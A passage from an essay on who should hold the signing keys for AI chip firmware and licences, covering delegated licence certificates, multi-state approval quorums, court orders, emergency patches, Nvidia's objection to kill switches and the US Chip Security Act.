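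People can instead authorise the machines that do the signing. Web certificate authorities already work this way, keeping a root key offline and using it to certify the keys that issue everyday certificates. Petrie doesn't describe such a scheme for licences, but a designer could build one like this:

1. Once a month, a quorum of people uses the offline key to sign a certificate for each online machine. The certificate contains the machine's public key, a serial number, the batch of chips it may license, and the most licences that any one block may accept under it, say 60.
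2. The machine keeps its private key in a hardware module and signs licences for owners who meet the agreed policy.
3. Each block verifies the certificate with its built-in public key, then verifies the licence with the key in the certificate.
4. The block burns a fuse for every licence it accepts, and refuses more when it reaches the limit.
5. Once a block has seen a certificate with a higher serial number, it rejects the older ones.

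With ten online machines, the quorum would make 120 signatures a year while the machines made 730 billion.

The limit in step 4 matters because Petrie's blocks have no clock. If a certificate had only an expiry date, a thief with a stolen online key could use the key indefinitely on chips that never received a newer certificate. With the limit, the thief gets at most a month's computation from each chip. The count has to survive a power cut, or the thief could reset it by switching the chip off and on. For a different kind of block, Petrie estimates that five years of daily licences would use about 2,000 fuses, so two licences a day would use about 3,650. An attacker might also cut off the voltage that burns the fuses, so a block should confirm that a fuse has burned before it adds to the allowance.

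All this would make each block larger. A designer could save space by having one central processor on the chip verify the certificates, but an attacker would then have to defeat only that processor instead of thousands of blocks.

How long a certificate lasts also determines how long the operators of the online machines could defy the quorum. If the quorum decided to stop licensing some chips and the operators refused to comply, they could keep licensing those chips for up to a month. Weekly certificates would cut this to a week but require four times as many meetings. The quorum could sign certificates a month or two ahead, as the DNS root's operators did during the pandemic, because it knows roughly what it will need to sign. But each certificate it hands over early extends the time the operators could defy it.

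Petrie also proposes some blocks that share a secret key with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the public-key blocks. Delegation would work badly for these secret-key blocks. If every block on a million chips used this design, the authoriser would have a database of a billion secrets, about 32 gigabytes, and the licensing machines would need it every day. Anyone who copied the database could license the chips for as long as the chips worked.

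### States as approvers

Petrie leaves open who would decide which chips get licences. *Part III* of the flexHEG proposal, which covers international security, considers how several states could jointly control the rules that chips enforce (Aarne and Petrie, 2025).

In the basic design, every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign any new firmware or rules. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one. If the approvers can't all agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current version.

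Requiring unanimity protects each state from rules aimed at it. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks in effect decide how strict the rules are, and adding approvers slows agreement. Smaller states could act together as a single approver.

The alternative is to require k of n votes for an update and give some states, or even large companies, more votes than others. A coalition could then slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand n − k votes each, so that any one of them could block an update alone. Blocking actually takes n − k + 1 votes. If an update needs 7 of 10 votes and a state withholds 3, the other 7 can still pass it, so the state needs 4.

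Unequal votes can leave some members with no influence. Suppose two large states have four votes each, two small states have one each, and an update needs seven. The small states' votes never affect the result, because the large states have enough with their eight votes if both agree, and only six votes remain if either refuses.

#### Extensions and secret double signing

Expiry dates prevent owners from ignoring new rules, but they also let a single approver shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would be especially tempted to do this. Requiring fewer signatures for extensions reduces this danger.

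They also make a different kind of cheating possible. All the approvers might publicly sign a stricter update, after which one of them secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that a newer version existed. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who could secretly extend old rules | Approvers who could lock chips by refusing |
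|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one | All three |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | All three | Any one |

Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove remotely which version they are running, with protection against going back to an older one. But a state could hide some of its chips in a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to later research.

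A public log with independent witnesses, like the one described earlier for firmware, may be simpler. If chips accepted only extensions that appeared in the log, the other approvers would at least see what had happened. They would still have to respond by other means, such as sanctions.

#### A baseline that nobody can revoke

When a chip's rules expire, it could fall back to a permanent baseline instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on small clusters with limited network connections, as well as models that certain authorities had once approved. A state that refused to sign could then do much less damage, and other states might be more willing to accept majority voting. But Aarne and Petrie think major states would reject an arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. They also expect the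 baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions.

#### Licences from any one state

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for an operating licence. Switching off a chip would then require all of those states to refuse to sign.

A 1-of-5 rule would stop one state from disabling another's chips, but a thief would need only one of the five keys. If each key has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is 9.6%. Any of the five states could also license a user whom the other four considered dangerous.

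Petrie's separate blocks would make the opposite arrangement easy to build. If each of three states' keys licensed a different third of a chip's blocks, the whole chip would need licences from all three states, without increasing the total number of signatures. Any one state could then switch off every chip.

### Chipmakers, customers, regulators and rival states

A chipmaker can gather signers from its own staff within hours, and they understand the code. But one break-in or one order from a manager could affect all of them, so a quorum within the company mostly protects against a single dishonest employee. Outside signers help against such a break-in or order only if the company can't reach the quorum without them.

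Rival chipmakers would be poor outside signers for firmware. They would learn about security flaws before customers had the fixes, and might profit from delaying them. Large customers have better incentives because they own the chips and suffer from both back doors and missing patches. But some also design competing chips, so the chipmaker might prefer an independent security laboratory.

Regulators seem better suited to the licence key. Who may run large numbers of AI chips is a public decision, and courts and legislators can hold a regulator responsible for it. Few regulators have the staff to judge a firmware release, and foreign customers may suspect that a regulator's signature serves its government's intelligence agencies.

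Rival states are the signers least likely to collude in secret, but they would be slow to approve anything, and each would probably want a veto. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for rules that bind all of them, but they make rival states a bad choice for approving routine fixes.

### Court orders

In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an attacker's iPhone. The phone ran only software signed by Apple, so the FBI couldn't use its own. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the following month after finding another way into the phone. No higher court decided whether the government could have forced Apple to sign.

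A chipmaker could receive a similar order. Splitting the key among its employees wouldn't help much, because the order would apply to the company. Adding signers in other countries would help more. If firmware needs four of seven signatures and no country has more than three signers, no single government can force a valid release or block one.

A signer's country of residence isn't enough to show which courts could compel them to sign. If a US company employs a signer in Germany, a US court might order the company to make its German subsidiary cooperate. The chipmaker should count a signer under every country whose courts have power over the signer, the employer or the place where the key is stored. An order may also forbid the signer to tell anyone about it, and the other signers could easily mistake a compelled signature for a voluntary one. If chips accept only logged firmware, an unexpected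 release would still appear in the log.

An international quorum can also block orders that many people would support, such as an order to stop licensing a company that had helped terrorists. A government might respond by banning the chips or by insisting that enough signers to block any signature stay within its borders. The chipmaker needs to know about this risk before production, while it can still change the first list of signers.

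### Urgent patches

Signers from several organisations are harder to reach in an emergency. Each might have a 5% chance of being absent from a planned meeting, but 30% may be more realistic at a few hours' notice on a weekend. At 30%, the chance of failing to assemble a quorum would be 13% under 4-of-7 and 35% under 5-of-7. Paying people to be on call would help considerably. If the chipmaker supplies three of the seven signers and keeps their absence rate at 5%, the risk under 4-of-7 falls to 2%, even with the other four at 30%.

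Requiring every state to approve changes could make an emergency much worse. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that discovers a flaw in a very large number of chips, uses it to escape the rules, and then refuses to sign any change, while the other states remain bound by the rules. A lower quorum for security fixes would prevent this, but a chip can't reliably tell a fix from a rule change because both arrive as new code.

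The flexHEG design offers a partial solution because a separate processor enforces the states' rules. A chipmaker could patch the AI chip's own firmware under its usual quorum, while the states would sign only changes to the separate processor's software. The states could also sign a stripped-down version of that software in advance. If somebody found a flaw, a smaller group could activate this version while all the states examined the full fix.

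### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they create single points of failure, and that a switch built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control. Reber cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave the authorities a way to decrypt messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

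One reply is that a quorum removes the most obvious single point of failure, a person or company able to misuse the key alone. Petrie's design also spreads the controls across thousands of blocks, which could use several signature algorithms. AI chips already have a comparable weakness, because anyone who controls the firmware root key could send out an update that disables them.

These replies deal better with theft than with breakdowns. A chip that needs licences stops working if nobody supplies them, whereas malicious firmware disables a chip only if somebody installs it. Every chip depends on the licensing service, however many people share the key. Using several algorithms makes licences harder to forge but could make breakdowns more common, because the chip needs nearly all its blocks to work and any one type could fail. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate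 use, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to reduce the risk.

The permanent baseline is a more convincing answer, because a failure would then restrict chips instead of stopping them. But the baseline would have to allow enough computation to keep hospitals and other essential services running, and that might also be enough for some of the uses the off-switch is supposed to prevent.

### The Chip Security Act

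US lawmakers have so far avoided this argument by concentrating on where chips are. As introduced in May 2025, the Senate version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The think tank American Compass reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 in March 2026. By July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill.

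Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, whose text could come out within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act was not yet law on 4 December.

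A detailed version from June shows what it might require. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying that exported AI chips haven't gone to prohibited destinations. Site inspections, declarations by reliable companies, and signals between the chip and a trusted server could all qualify. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chip for location tracking, and its requirements don't apply to chips in the United States.

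The amendment doesn't mention signing keys or who should hold them. Who holds them would still matter if chips reported their location through firmware, because anyone with the firmware key could make the chips report a false location. The amendment would also have the department study, within two years, how easily people could tamper with stronger protections. That study might lead to rules for signing keys.

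Nvidia seems more willing to accept tracking than kill switches. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". On 30 November 2026, according to Faisal, Nvidia said it would make some cloud companies outside the United States install software that can track its processors for US audits.

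### An example assignment

Here is one possible assignment for a new chip that will be sold in several countries and can check multiple firmware signatures itself. The last row applies only if states agree on common rules.

| Key | Signers | Quorum | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware root key | Three chipmaker employees and four outside organisations | 4-of-7 | Multisignature check on the chip |
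| Key that changes the signer list | Seven other people, with no more than two from any employer or country | 5-of-7 | Multisignature check on the chip |
| Offline licence key | Public agencies from four countries, the chipmaker, a customer and a security laboratory | 4-of-7 | Threshold signature, with the shares inside modules |
| Online licence keys | Machines | One machine per licence, within the limits in its certificate | Security blocks and rules in each machine |
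| Key for international rules | Five states or blocs | 5-of-5 for new rules, 3-of-5 for extensions | Multisignature check on the flexHEG processor |

The firmware root key should need four of seven signers, three from the chipmaker and four from outside. The chipmaker then needs only one outsider to release a patch, so it can act quickly but not alone. No outsider should be in the chipmaker's home country, and no more than three should be in any other, so that no one country's courts can compel four signers. The four outsiders could in theory sign without the chipmaker, but all of them would have to collude, and their names would be on the file.

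Whoever controls the signer list can take over the firmware key permanently, while a legitimate change to the list can usually wait a few weeks. This justifies requiring a fifth signature to change the list, as long as the chip locks the stored list before it starts ordinary firmware. A reserve list, signed in advance, would allow recovery from the permanent loss of three keys.

A 4-of-7 quorum suits the offline licence key, whose misuse and loss could both be disastrous, because it takes four signers to authorise licences wrongly and four to withhold them from everyone. The four agencies can act without the companies, but the companies can't outvote them, and no agency can switch chips off alone. The security blocks are too small to check several signatures comfortably, so the signers would jointly produce one. Nobody has built the blocks yet, so a designer could have them verify Schnorr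 signatures instead of ECDSA, which would let the signers use FROST.

The chipmaker should assume that somebody will eventually steal one of its online licence keys. It should decide how much unlicensed computation it could tolerate and set the limit on each certificate accordingly.

**International rules.** States are unlikely to give up their veto over new rules, so the example requires all five to agree to adopt one. Any three can extend the existing rules, so it also takes three to extend them secretly or to lock everyone's chips by refusing to extend them. Two close allies would still need a third state to do either.
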